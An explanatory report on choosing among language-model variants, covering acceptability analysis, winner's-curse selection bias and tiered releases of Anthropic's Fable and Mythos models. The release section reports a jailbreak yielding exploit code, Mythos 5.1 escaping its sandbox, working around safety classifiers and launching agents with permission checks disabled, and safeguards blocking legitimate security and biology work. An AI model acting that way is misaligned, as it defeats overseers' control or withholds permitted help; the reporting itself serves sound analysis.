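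The table shows these shares for exchange rates spread evenly from 0 to 12. The middle column treats the measured scores as exact. The last column also allows for sampling error, again assuming independent, normally distributed errors, and its figures are approximate.

| Variant | Wins with exact scores | Wins with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 11% |
| B | 0% | 17% |
| C | 77% | 49% |
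| D | 0% | 2% |
| E | 16% | 17% |
| F | 3% | 4% |

C is well ahead with or without sampling error, but the error reduces its share from about three-quarters to about half, and B's share grows the most. At a rate of 9.5, for example, the weighted scores of A, B and C are 58.2, 58.4 and 59.6, with standard errors of 2.4 to 3.5 points, so any of the three could truly be best.

SMAA also identifies the preferences that would justify each option, as *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains. An option's central weight vector is the average of the preferences for which it wins. With exact scores, C's corresponds to an exchange rate of about 6.8 points of capability per point of harm avoided, and E's to about 1.3. The confidence factor is the probability that an option is actually best for someone who holds its central preferences.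 For C, it is about 62%. A decision maker can use these figures to consider whether avoiding a point of harm is worth closer to seven points of capability or closer to one.

The shares depend heavily on the range of rates, which somebody has to choose, so it is a mistake to read them as votes. With exact scores and rates from 0 to 4, E would win 47% of the time and C 44%. With rates from 0 to 24, A would win 52% and C 38%. Decision makers should therefore settle the range before they look at the shares, for instance by ruling out rates they find absurd.

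The drug industry already uses SMAA to weigh benefits against side effects, according to interviews in *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment*. In a case study in *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*, E, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared rimonabant, a weight-loss drug withdrawn in Europe in 2009, with a placebo. When they used fixed weights from colleagues in medical and regulatory roles, small adjustments to the weights changed which option came out ahead. Weights from colleagues standing in for lay people favoured the drug, and that result was fairly stable. SMAA can use a range or a ranking of weights instead, so people don't have to give exact weights when they are unsure of them.

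### How people choose from a displayed front

There is little direct evidence, and none of it concerns the release of language models. In the closest experiment, *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) recruited 301 people online and kept the 286 who passed an attention check. The task concerned software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Two groups could explore a family of models with different trade-offs, one through a diagram and the other through text. A third group had no display.

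People answered 37% of the questions about trade-offs correctly without a display, 56% with the diagram and 66% with the text. Part of the gain may come from looking up answers, since participants could use the display while answering. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the trade-offs, so people who need a display may not realise it.

The participants then chose very different models. On the trade-off between overall errors and unequal treatment of groups, 22% chose the model with the least inequality, 17% chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose models in between. If people differ this much in how they judge capability and harm, which variant the developer releases will often depend on who looks at the front. One of the criminal justice experts Yu and colleagues interviewed said the interface could make the trade-off clear but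 could not help with the normative questions.

People may not agree with their own earlier choices either. Müller and colleagues gave physicians sliders to explore treatment plans for 22 patients they had previously treated. Two weeks later, the physicians compared their own plans with the planners' plans, without knowing which was which. They preferred the planner's plan in 12 cases and their own in 5, with no preference in the other 5. The difference is not statistically significant, and the physicians considered all the plans acceptable. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the person accountable for a decision will reach a better compromise by using the sliders themselves. The physicians did report understanding the trade-offs better.

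Ceyhan summarises observations by the decision researchers Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius that people using interactive methods often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired. Their final choice can also depend on where they started and which options they saw along the way. Showing all six variants at once avoids most of these problems. For a larger set, two people could start from opposite ends of the front and compare their final choices.

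Dominated variants may also influence the choice. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines the attraction effect as a reversal of someone's preference between two options after a decoy is added that is worse in every respect than one of them but not the other. C dominates D but E does not, so listing D could make C more attractive relative to E. The effect is not reliable. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports a lottery experiment that found none, possibly because the lotteries were complicated enough to hide the dominance. That result offers little reassurance here, because dominance is easy to spot in a table with two scores per variant. Hiding D completely would be wrong, because it has a 31% chance of being on the true front, but the developer could list it separately with that probability beside it.

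### When methods disagree

Critics of formal decision methods point out that different methods give different answers on the same data, so an analyst can choose whichever method gives the answer they want. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2022) give an example in *A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis*. They used data from a trial of antidepressants with about 100 patients per group, and scored each treatment on its response rate and three side effects. They then combined the scores using four different formulas, with weights matched so that all four expressed roughly the same priorities.

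| Formula | Probability that fluoxetine has a better balance than placebo |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7% |
| Weighted sum with interaction terms | 9% |
| Weighted product | 37% |
| Scale loss score | 47% |

These figures are for equal weights. The last two formulas heavily penalise any option that does very badly on one measure, and the placebo's response rate was near the bottom of the scale. The weighted sum lets the placebo's mild side effects make up for that. The formulas differ in whether they let good results elsewhere offset a very poor result on one measure, and a decision maker can say directly whether they should. When Menzies and colleagues compared fluoxetine with another drug, venlafaxine, under equal weights, all four formulas gave venlafaxine a chance of about 2%.

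Different methods can produce similar rankings. Nguyen, Pham and Vu (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods*, ranked 30 Vietnamese banks with four methods, and two of them almost exactly reproduced the ranking from an established rating system. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, recommend applying several methods. This is a sensible check if the analyst reports all the results and explains any differences. Agreement among most of the methods is weak evidence for a choice, because several of them may share the same questionable assumption.

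### Choosing after seeing the results

The most serious objection is that people choosing from a displayed front can use it to justify the variant they already favour. A manager who wants to release E for commercial reasons can find an argument for it in the chart, and a fixed harm limit is meant to prevent this.

The developer can reduce the problem and still show decision makers the front. Before seeing any scores, the decision maker can write down which exchange rates they rule out. Someone who has ruled out every rate below 3 can't later justify E by its measured scores, because E wins only at rates below 2.2. The analyst can also remove the variants' names, so that nobody knows which one the product team favours, and ask for the choice again a week or two later, much as Müller and colleagues did.

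Decision makers can look at the front before setting a limit on harm and still get a statistical guarantee. Pareto Testing requires the developer to fix the limit before seeing the fresh results, but the developer can see the selection set first. The decision maker can therefore study the measured front, set a limit knowing how much measured capability it gives up, and then use fresh prompts to test which variants pass. The decision maker could still choose a limit to suit a favourite variant, which is a further reason to let outsiders set the limit for severe harms.

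A display can mislead an honest decision maker too. On a plain plot, the front bends visibly at C, and few viewers would guess that the bend could as easily be at E. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (Gao, Nie and Li, 2019) compared six ways of plotting a front and found that none gave a full understanding by itself. The analyst should add error bars and each variant's probability of being on the true front, and should also say which differences the test is too small to resolve. A decision maker choosing between C and E needs to know that before weighing four points of capability against 1.8 points of harm.

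## Releasing several variants to different users

A developer can release two or more variants and decide who may use each, rather than choosing one for everybody as in the methods described so far. Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable models in pairs that share the same weights. The Fable version is for the general public, and the Mythos version, which has some safeguards relaxed, is for users Anthropic has vetted.

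### Why one variant may not suit everyone

Users differ in how much they gain from capability and in how likely they are to misuse it. Suppose the developer in the running example can vet some of its users, such as the security teams of banks and hospitals. The developer values preventing one harmful response as much as solving 1,000 tasks, whoever sent the request. The table splits the monthly traffic assumed earlier into two groups, again with invented figures.

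| | Vetted users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Useful tasks a month | 2 million | 8 million |
| Harmful requests a month | 1,000 | 49,000 |
| One point of capability, in solved tasks | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| One point of harm, in harmful responses | 10 | 490 |
| Exchange rate | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| Best variant | E | C |

The developer weighs harm from both groups equally, but the exchange rates differ because vetted users send far fewer harmful requests for each useful task. Giving vetted users E instead of C adds 80,000 solved tasks a month and 18 harmful responses, which the developer counts as a loss of 18,000 tasks. Giving E to everyone would add 400,000 solved tasks and 900 harmful responses, a loss of 900,000. Releasing one variant to everyone therefore means either fewer solved tasks for vetted users or more harm from the rest.

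Vetting also supplies information that a request may lack. A security tester and a criminal can use the same words to ask for help breaking into a network, so a filter that checks only the request must allow both or block both. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

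Anthropic did not release its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In April 2026, it gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations under an initiative called Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), noting that Anthropic wanted to give the whole software industry time to prepare. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card,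 which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as the company's first for a model it had not made commercially available.

The first pair followed on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse, screen each request to Fable 5, the public version. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead if the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that seems to be part of an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. The user sees a notice when this happens. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones still on.

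Three days later, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier.

In September, Anthropic changed some of the restrictions with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code. Life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.1 through a verification programme, and Anthropic planned to add the model to a similar programme for security professionals. All Anthropic's enterprise customers could also use Claude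 Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. These customers benefited from the less restricted variant but could not give it their own instructions.

The November pair kept this structure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, most applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Security teams can apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2 and on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the choice of safeguards no longer depends on the choice of model.

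OpenAI seems to separate its variants too. Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 uses GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's entry, except on the hacking test CyScenarioBench, where it uses GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but each company used its own tasks, so the difference means little. Whom OpenAI gives access to and how it checks them matter more for comparing the two schemes, and neither can be learned from a score.

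### What the stricter setting costs

In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even at that rate, they could seriously disrupt the work of a small profession. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response among the benign uses its classifiers are not meant to block. Lee's account is one expert's early test, but it concerns the people a cybersecurity model could help most.

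Biologists lost even more at first, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The update should mostly help with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. After the update, Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not rely on it.

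The safeguards can also interfere with work that has nothing to do with hacking or biology. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that a model carries out through a command line, with an emphasis on subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. Anthropic's tables give these results for Fable and Mythos:

| Test and version | Fable | Mythos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
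| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5 | 42% | 45% | 3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, version 5.2 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 points |

The last row comes from a different test, so it doesn't establish that the loss has shrunk. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap to tasks where "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The released version of Fable 5.1 may therefore lose less.

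The blog post's claim that the gap is real, based on a standard error of only about two points per model, is too confident. If the errors on the two scores are independent, standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on each give a standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points on the difference, and the 95% range for the gap runs from about zero to about ten points. Both variants attempted the same 66 tasks, so a paired comparison would probably narrow the range. The footnote is good evidence that the safeguards lower the score on this test, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

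Most users can't expect to get Mythos, so they may care more about how Fable compares with the other models they can use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the practical alternative to falling back 5% of the time to Opus is using Opus all the time. The September results support this. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 solved 52.6% of tasks and Opus 5 solved 29.0%, a difference of around four standard errors. Anthropic makes a similar argument about timing, saying that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The August update came two months after launch, so that estimate seems fair.

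### Safety margins

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A simple calculation shows why a developer might want one. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can detect. Blocking a harmless request loses a benefit b, and answering a harmful one does damage H. Blocking is the better choice when

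qH > (1 − q)b, or equivalently q > b / (b + H).

If a harmful response does as much damage as 1,000 solved tasks do good, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a more capable model could do ten times as much damage, the cutoff falls to about 0.01%. The developer then has to block many more harmless requests, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. A fallback model lowers the cutoff further, because users whose requests are blocked still get an answer and so lose less.

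The cutoff works only if the classifier estimates q correctly, and attackers use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past safeguards, to make dangerous requests look harmless. A margin gives some protection because a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly may unlock only the harmless requests next to it.

Anthropic says this is what happened in June. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the jailbreak had reached only routine defensive work inside the margin. Its new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

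Doubt about measurements or safeguards affected which variant of Fable 5.1 the public received, in both cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic said it chose a wider margin on cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking and the classifiers still needed to become more robust and produce fewer false positives. On biology, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, and it kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5.

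Unlike a plain weighted sum, this approach accounts for uncertainty, which suits a harm like biological misuse, where Anthropic describes the possible damage as catastrophic. But Anthropic explains its margins with words and sketches instead of numbers, so outsiders can't judge whether they are too wide. Margins that are too wide also do harm when they keep defenders from fixing their software. It would help if Anthropic published the share of harmless requests that the classifiers block in each field.

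### When access checks fail

Trusted access depends on the developer knowing who its users are. An attacker might lie in an application, steal an account or already work for an approved organisation. The June suspension showed that a developer may be able to verify little about its users, because Anthropic couldn't separate them by nationality even when the government required it.

In the example, the extra 80,000 solved tasks from giving vetted users E are worth as much as avoiding 80 harmful responses. E gives 1.8 more harmful responses than C for every 100 harmful requests, so the extra harm cancels the benefit if vetted accounts send about 4,400 harmful requests a month, instead of the 1,000 the developer expected. That would happen if only 7% of the harmful requests from everyone else moved to vetted accounts. The real threshold may be lower, since people willing to deceive a vetting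 team probably have worse plans than the average misuser.

One argument for trusted access is that the developer can watch a small group closely and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. Anthropic keeps traffic from all models of this class for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The argument is convincing for slow, repeated misuse but much weaker for a biological weapon, where one undetected success could be enough.

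Tighter checks also exclude legitimate users. According to paddo, the life sciences programme initially accepted only US organisations, so a vaccine researcher in Kenya would have had to use the stricter variant even for harmless work.

### Measuring each variant

A developer that releases two variants needs to know each one's harm rate under the conditions in which people will use it. The harm rates quoted earlier for Fable 5.1, with and without the consumer system prompt, come from tests without production safeguards such as real-time probes. They are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the harm rate of the complete product.

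Testing the complete product matters because another model writes some of the answers. In an audit of simulated conversations, Anthropic found that falling back to other models made Fable 5.1's behaviour slightly worse on several measures because those models are less aligned. They are also less able to help an attacker, so using them does not necessarily increase the danger. In one of the attack tests that paddo cites from the system card, a fallback model handled 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came from its responses rather than from Fable 5.1's 2,826 answers. A test of Fable 5.1's weights alone would have missed these failures.

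More releases also mean more chances for a harmful variant to pass by luck. Suppose the developer sets a 2% harm limit for the public and a 5% limit for vetted users, and allows a 5% chance of any mistake across both releases. If it splits that 5% evenly, each test uses the 2.5% level. C's p-value on the fresh prompts was 0.04, so C would fail and the public would get B. The developer can avoid this by fixing the limits and a single test order beforehand. It could test A, B and C against the 2% limit, then E against the 5% limit, each at the full 5% level. C would pass as before, and E would pass with a p-value of about 0.006. The developer should measure harm for vetted users on prompts that resemble theirs, which may require a separate test set.

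### Other developers' models and withheld models

Even perfect access checks would cover only one developer's models, and an attacker whom those models refuse can try another with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the safeguards of four leading models and finds that the estimated cost of breaking them differs by a factor of more than 100. Fable 5 was one of the two that held up, though FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, stresses that this does not certify either model as secure.

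If the weaker system offers the same dangerous help as Mythos, Anthropic's safeguards inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm, but if Mythos is well ahead, they still keep attackers from getting help they can't find elsewhere. Anthropic makes this comparison for vulnerabilities. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding those that other widely available models cannot find, and is more willing to allow the rest. The right level of restriction can therefore change when a competitor releases a model, even if Anthropic's own model stays the same.

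Restricting or withholding a model reduces misuse by outsiders but doesn't change how the model behaves. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. Its monitoring of internal use also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no goal of its own. Even so, a model that runs inside a company can reach code and systems that the public can't. A developer that keeps its most capable variant for staff or partners still needs to contain and monitor it, and should set a harm limit for those uses before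 giving any of them access.

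## How sampling error changes which variant is chosen

The main approaches to choosing a variant differ first in how much the developer relies on the measured front. Under a harm limit with Pareto Testing, the developer uses the front only as a list of candidates and tests them again on fresh prompts. A developer who uses a weighted sum, or a decision maker who picks from a chart, relies on the selection-set scores themselves. Those scores contain sampling error, and a variant is more likely to be chosen when the error makes it look better than it is.

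### The winner's curse

Suppose ten variants all have a true harm rate of 2%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 harmful prompts. (These numbers are invented, like those of the running example.) The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 points, so a typical variant will miss 2% by roughly that much in one direction or the other. The lowest score will miss by more. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest measured harm rate will be about

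2 − 1.54 × 0.44 ≈ 1.3%.

Each variant's measured harm rate is right on average, but a developer that releases the variant with the lowest measured rate and reports that rate, 1.3%, understates the variant's true harm rate by about a third. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-scoring option to be worse than its score because it scored best partly by luck.

The winner's curse gets worse with more variants, but longer tests reduce it. The lowest measured rate would average about 1.5% among four such variants and about 1.2% among 16. With ten variants and 4,000 prompts each, it would average 1.7%.

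Real differences between the variants also weaken the curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let e be the standard error of each score, s the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, and κ the number of standard deviations by which the best of several draws beats the mean (1.54 for ten). If everything follows a normal distribution, the winner's score is too good by an average of

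κe² / √(s² + e²).

If the variants all have the same true harm rate (s = 0), the overstatement is κe, which is 0.7 points in the example. If the true harm rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.44 points, the overstatement falls to about 0.5 points, and half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average variant is real.

The winner's curse applies to every variant on a measured front, because a variant with unlucky measurement errors is more likely to be dominated. It also affects a harm limit if the developer simply compares measured rates with the limit. If ten variants each have a true harm rate of 2.5% and are each tested on 1,000 prompts, the chance that at least one appears to meet a 2% limit is about 86%.

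### Overstating the winner and choosing the wrong variant

The winner's curse doesn't always lead to a bad choice. The ten variants above are equally harmful, so releasing the luckiest one only makes the reported score wrong. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two losses, overstatement and regret. Overstatement is the chosen option's measured score minus its true score. Regret is the best option's true score minus the chosen option's true score, and it does not depend on what the developer reports.

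Overstatement and regret are linked. Suppose the true weighted scores were 64.5 for C and 65.5 for E, the best variant, and the developer chose C because it measured 66.7. C's measured score overstates its true score by 2.2 points. Of these, 1.0 is regret, the difference between the true scores of E and C, and 1.2 is the difference between C's measured score and E's true score.

At an exchange rate of 3, C's measured score is 66.7 and E's is 65.3, a lead of 1.4 points. Each standard error combines the error in capability with three times the error in harm:

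- C: √(1.45² + (3 × 0.33)²) ≈ 1.8
- E: √(1.39² + (3 × 0.53)²) ≈ 2.1
- C's lead over E: about 2.7.

The lead is therefore only half its standard error. Under the same assumptions (independent, normally distributed errors and no prior knowledge), the probability that E is truly better is about 0.3.

If E is better than C, it is probably not much better. Averaged over the possible true scores, choosing C loses about 0.5 points compared with the better of the two, while choosing E loses about 1.9, so C is still the right choice on this evidence.

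Berman and colleagues also give the expected regret for a known true lead. If the better of two variants truly leads by Δ, and the measured lead has a standard error of τ, expected regret is Δ × Φ(−Δ/τ), the size of the mistake times its probability. The expected overstatement of whichever variant wins is τ × φ(Δ/τ), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With the standard error from the example, these formulas give:

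| True lead of the better variant | Expected overstatement of the winner | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1.4 points | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 points | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 points | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Average regret never exceeds about half a point, because a worse variant is rarely chosen unless the variants are close, and then little is lost. The chosen variant's score is overstated most when the variants are equal and the choice doesn't matter. Choosing by a weighted sum can therefore give a reasonable choice but a misleading report. Small mistakes matter more under a harm limit, because a variant even slightly over the limit violates it.

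### Fronts that change on new data

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) examines how a whole Pareto front changes when its models are scored on new data. It used a dataset of 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks, with 60% for training, 20% for validation (the selection set) and 20% for a final test. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, with settings chosen at random. Each was scored on precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of relevant cases that are flagged. The front was computed from the validation scores, but on the test data some models on that front dominated others.

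One could drop the dominated members and report the rest. Feurer and colleagues reject this because a user who had only the validation scores might have picked one of the dropped models. It would also reward a program for returning as many models as possible and letting the test data choose among them. They compute two fronts instead, both from the members of the validation front:

- The optimistic front contains the members that no other member dominates on the test data.
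- The pessimistic front contains the members that dominate no other member on the test data.

Suppose new items put E at 74% capability with a 3.3% harm rate and F at 73% with 6.1%, while A, B and C keep their scores. E now dominates F. The optimistic front is A, B, C and E, and the pessimistic front is A, B, C and F. If none of these five variants dominated another, the two fronts would be the same.

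Feurer and colleagues compare fronts using a single number, the hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area of the score combinations that are better than a fixed reference point and that some front member matches or beats. A better front covers a larger area. In the running example, with a reference point of 60% capability and a 6% harm rate, the front covers 2 × 5.6 for A, 4 × 5.2 for B, 4 × 4.9 for C, 4 × 3.1 for E and 1 × 0.2 for F, going up in capability, for a total of 64.2.

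The table gives the results for random forests. The gap is the optimistic hypervolume minus the pessimistic one.

| Settings tried | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic, on test data | Pessimistic, on test data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |

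The validation hypervolume can only grow as the program tries more settings. Between 200 and 500 settings it rose from 0.643 to 0.656, but the pessimistic hypervolume fell from 0.606 to 0.572. The rise in the optimistic hypervolume suggests that the longer search found better models, but the search also added worse ones to the front, and a user could not use the validation scores to tell them apart. With a simpler linear model, both test hypervolumes fell over the same range, although the validation hypervolume rose slightly.

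This is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of its size. Feurer and colleagues chose the dataset partly because it is small enough to make scores vary a lot, and they left repeated runs for later work. The test set contained only 200 people, so some members of the front may have been dominated there by chance.

A theoretical result supports using measured fronts despite sampling error. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2022) proves that, when error bounds hold for all models at once, for every model on the true front there is some model on the measured front that is worse by at most twice the error bound on any measure. But the measured front can also contain models that are far from the true front.

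In one example, the labels are coin flips. Every model is wrong half the time on new data, so only the simplest models are on the true front. On a finite sample, more complicated models fit the coin flips better, so the measured front fills up with complicated models that are no more accurate on new data than the simplest ones. A measured front is therefore a reasonable list of candidates, but being on it is weak evidence that a model is good.

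The guarantee is loose for an ordinary-sized test. Under the joint bounds calculated earlier for Zhao and Eckman's screening procedure, a developer that dropped D because C dominates it could lose more than seven points of capability.

### Do the best-looking checkpoints stay best?

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured the winner's curse in 75 language model training runs, most of them on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that scored best on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. Averaged over 200 splits per run, the chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it and by 0.05 points on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

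Chang and colleagues found that more validation data improved the choice of checkpoint only slightly. In 60 mathematics runs, using just over 300 validation examples instead of 32 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. With the larger set, the chosen checkpoint was 0.01 points more accurate than the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. A developer choosing among neighbouring checkpoints may therefore gain nothing over using the last one. This result doesn't carry over to variants as different as A and F, and the study measured only accuracy.

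In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a search agent with four billion parameters and choosing checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ, two sets of factual questions, but only 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions per dataset. Overall, scores were 7 to 11 points lower on the larger tests, and some neighbouring checkpoints changed places in the ranking, though the version of the agent that Verma had ranked first stayed first.

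Luck alone could explain these drops, since the standard error on 36 questions is about 8 points, but other factors may have contributed. Verma reports overall scores of 30.8% and 23.1% from two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset. Something other than the choice of questions also affected those scores, and Verma has not reconciled them.

Repeated selection on the same items is even worse. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites and keeps the best one if it beats the current instructions on a small, fixed selection set. In a pre-registered study of four combinations of model and task, the final selection-set score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

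Some of the reported progress was entirely false. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 items showed gains of 12.5 points on classifying questions and 14.1 on classifying bank customers' requests, but accuracy on the separate items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. These figures come from only four runs per task, but a published prompt optimiser, GEPA, gave similar results. When it started from a strong program with 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

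A developer with 1,000 useful tasks should expect much smaller errors in capability, but errors in harm rates can still be large because those rates rest on so few harmful responses. C's standard error is 30% of its measured harm rate. By comparison, a model that gets half its answers right on a 16-item test has a standard error of 25% of its score.

### Measuring again on fresh items

The most dependable way to correct the winner's score is to measure it again on a fresh set of items. The luck that helped the winner on the selection set does not carry over, so the new score is right on average. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain. It also cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The remaining error is as large as many of the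 gains, so a small fresh set can reveal a falsely reported gain without settling a close choice.

If the total number of items is fixed, holding some out for a fresh score leaves fewer for selection, which makes choosing the wrong variant more likely. Suppose C truly leads E by 1.4 points at an exchange rate of 3. Selecting on all 1,000 items of each kind gives an expected regret of 0.43 points. Selecting on half of them and keeping the rest for a fresh score raises it to 0.50. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that uncorrected selection on all the data gave the lowest regret, even though sample splitting and related methods gave better estimates when the options were close. In this example the increase in regret is small, and getting an unbiased score probably justifies it.

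The three views use fresh items differently:

- For a harm limit they are essential, because the error guarantee comes from them.
- For a weighted sum, retesting only C would correct its reported score but could not show that E was better, so the developer should retest both.
- For a choice from a chart, the chart should show fresh scores for every serious candidate. The retest also gives the developer the optimistic and pessimistic fronts.

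If the developer then changes its choice because of the fresh scores, it has used them for selection, and the winner's curse biases them too, though less if only two or three candidates remain.

Old scores can sometimes be useful after selection. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a developer that has picked a model and wants to know whether an update improves it. On fresh tasks, the developer must run both models. On the selection set, it already has the old model's answers, so it runs only the update and can compare up to twice as many tasks on the same budget. The old model was chosen partly because of lucky scores on that set, so the update has to beat an inflated score, which tends to block false upgrades.

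Their test counts only the tasks on which the two models differ. Suppose the update solves 32 tasks that the old model failed and fails 18 that the old model solved. If the two were equally good, each of these 50 tasks would be like a fair coin flip, and the chance of 32 or more successes would be about 3%. The update therefore passes at the 5% level.

Chen and Li prove that this test keeps its error rate after selection if the old model scored best on the same measure and the developer fixed the method of updating before seeing the scores. The proof doesn't cover C, which is neither the most capable variant nor the least harmful. In the two experiments they planned in advance, mixing reused and fresh tasks was not clearly more accurate than using only fresh tasks at the same cost. Reuse can save money on routine updates, but a developer choosing from a front should still pay for fresh tasks.

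Testing on fresh prompts removes only errors that vary with the prompts. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities where no method could beat random assignment. A standard evaluation, which used a predictive model to fill in unobserved outcomes, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also show that splitting the data doesn't remove this error, because the predictions can be biased. Similarly, if a grader misses one type of harmful response, selection will favour variants that produce it, and the same grader will miss it again on fresh prompts.

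### Shrinking and adjusting scores

Shrinkage corrects scores without new items by moving each one towards the average of its group. Berman and colleagues use

corrected score = α × measured score + (1 − α) × group mean, with α = s² / (s² + e²),

where s and e have the same meaning as before. The developer estimates s² by taking the variance of the measured scores and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. For the ten identical variants almost nothing would usually remain, so α would be close to zero and the lowest score would move from 1.3% most of the way back to 2%.

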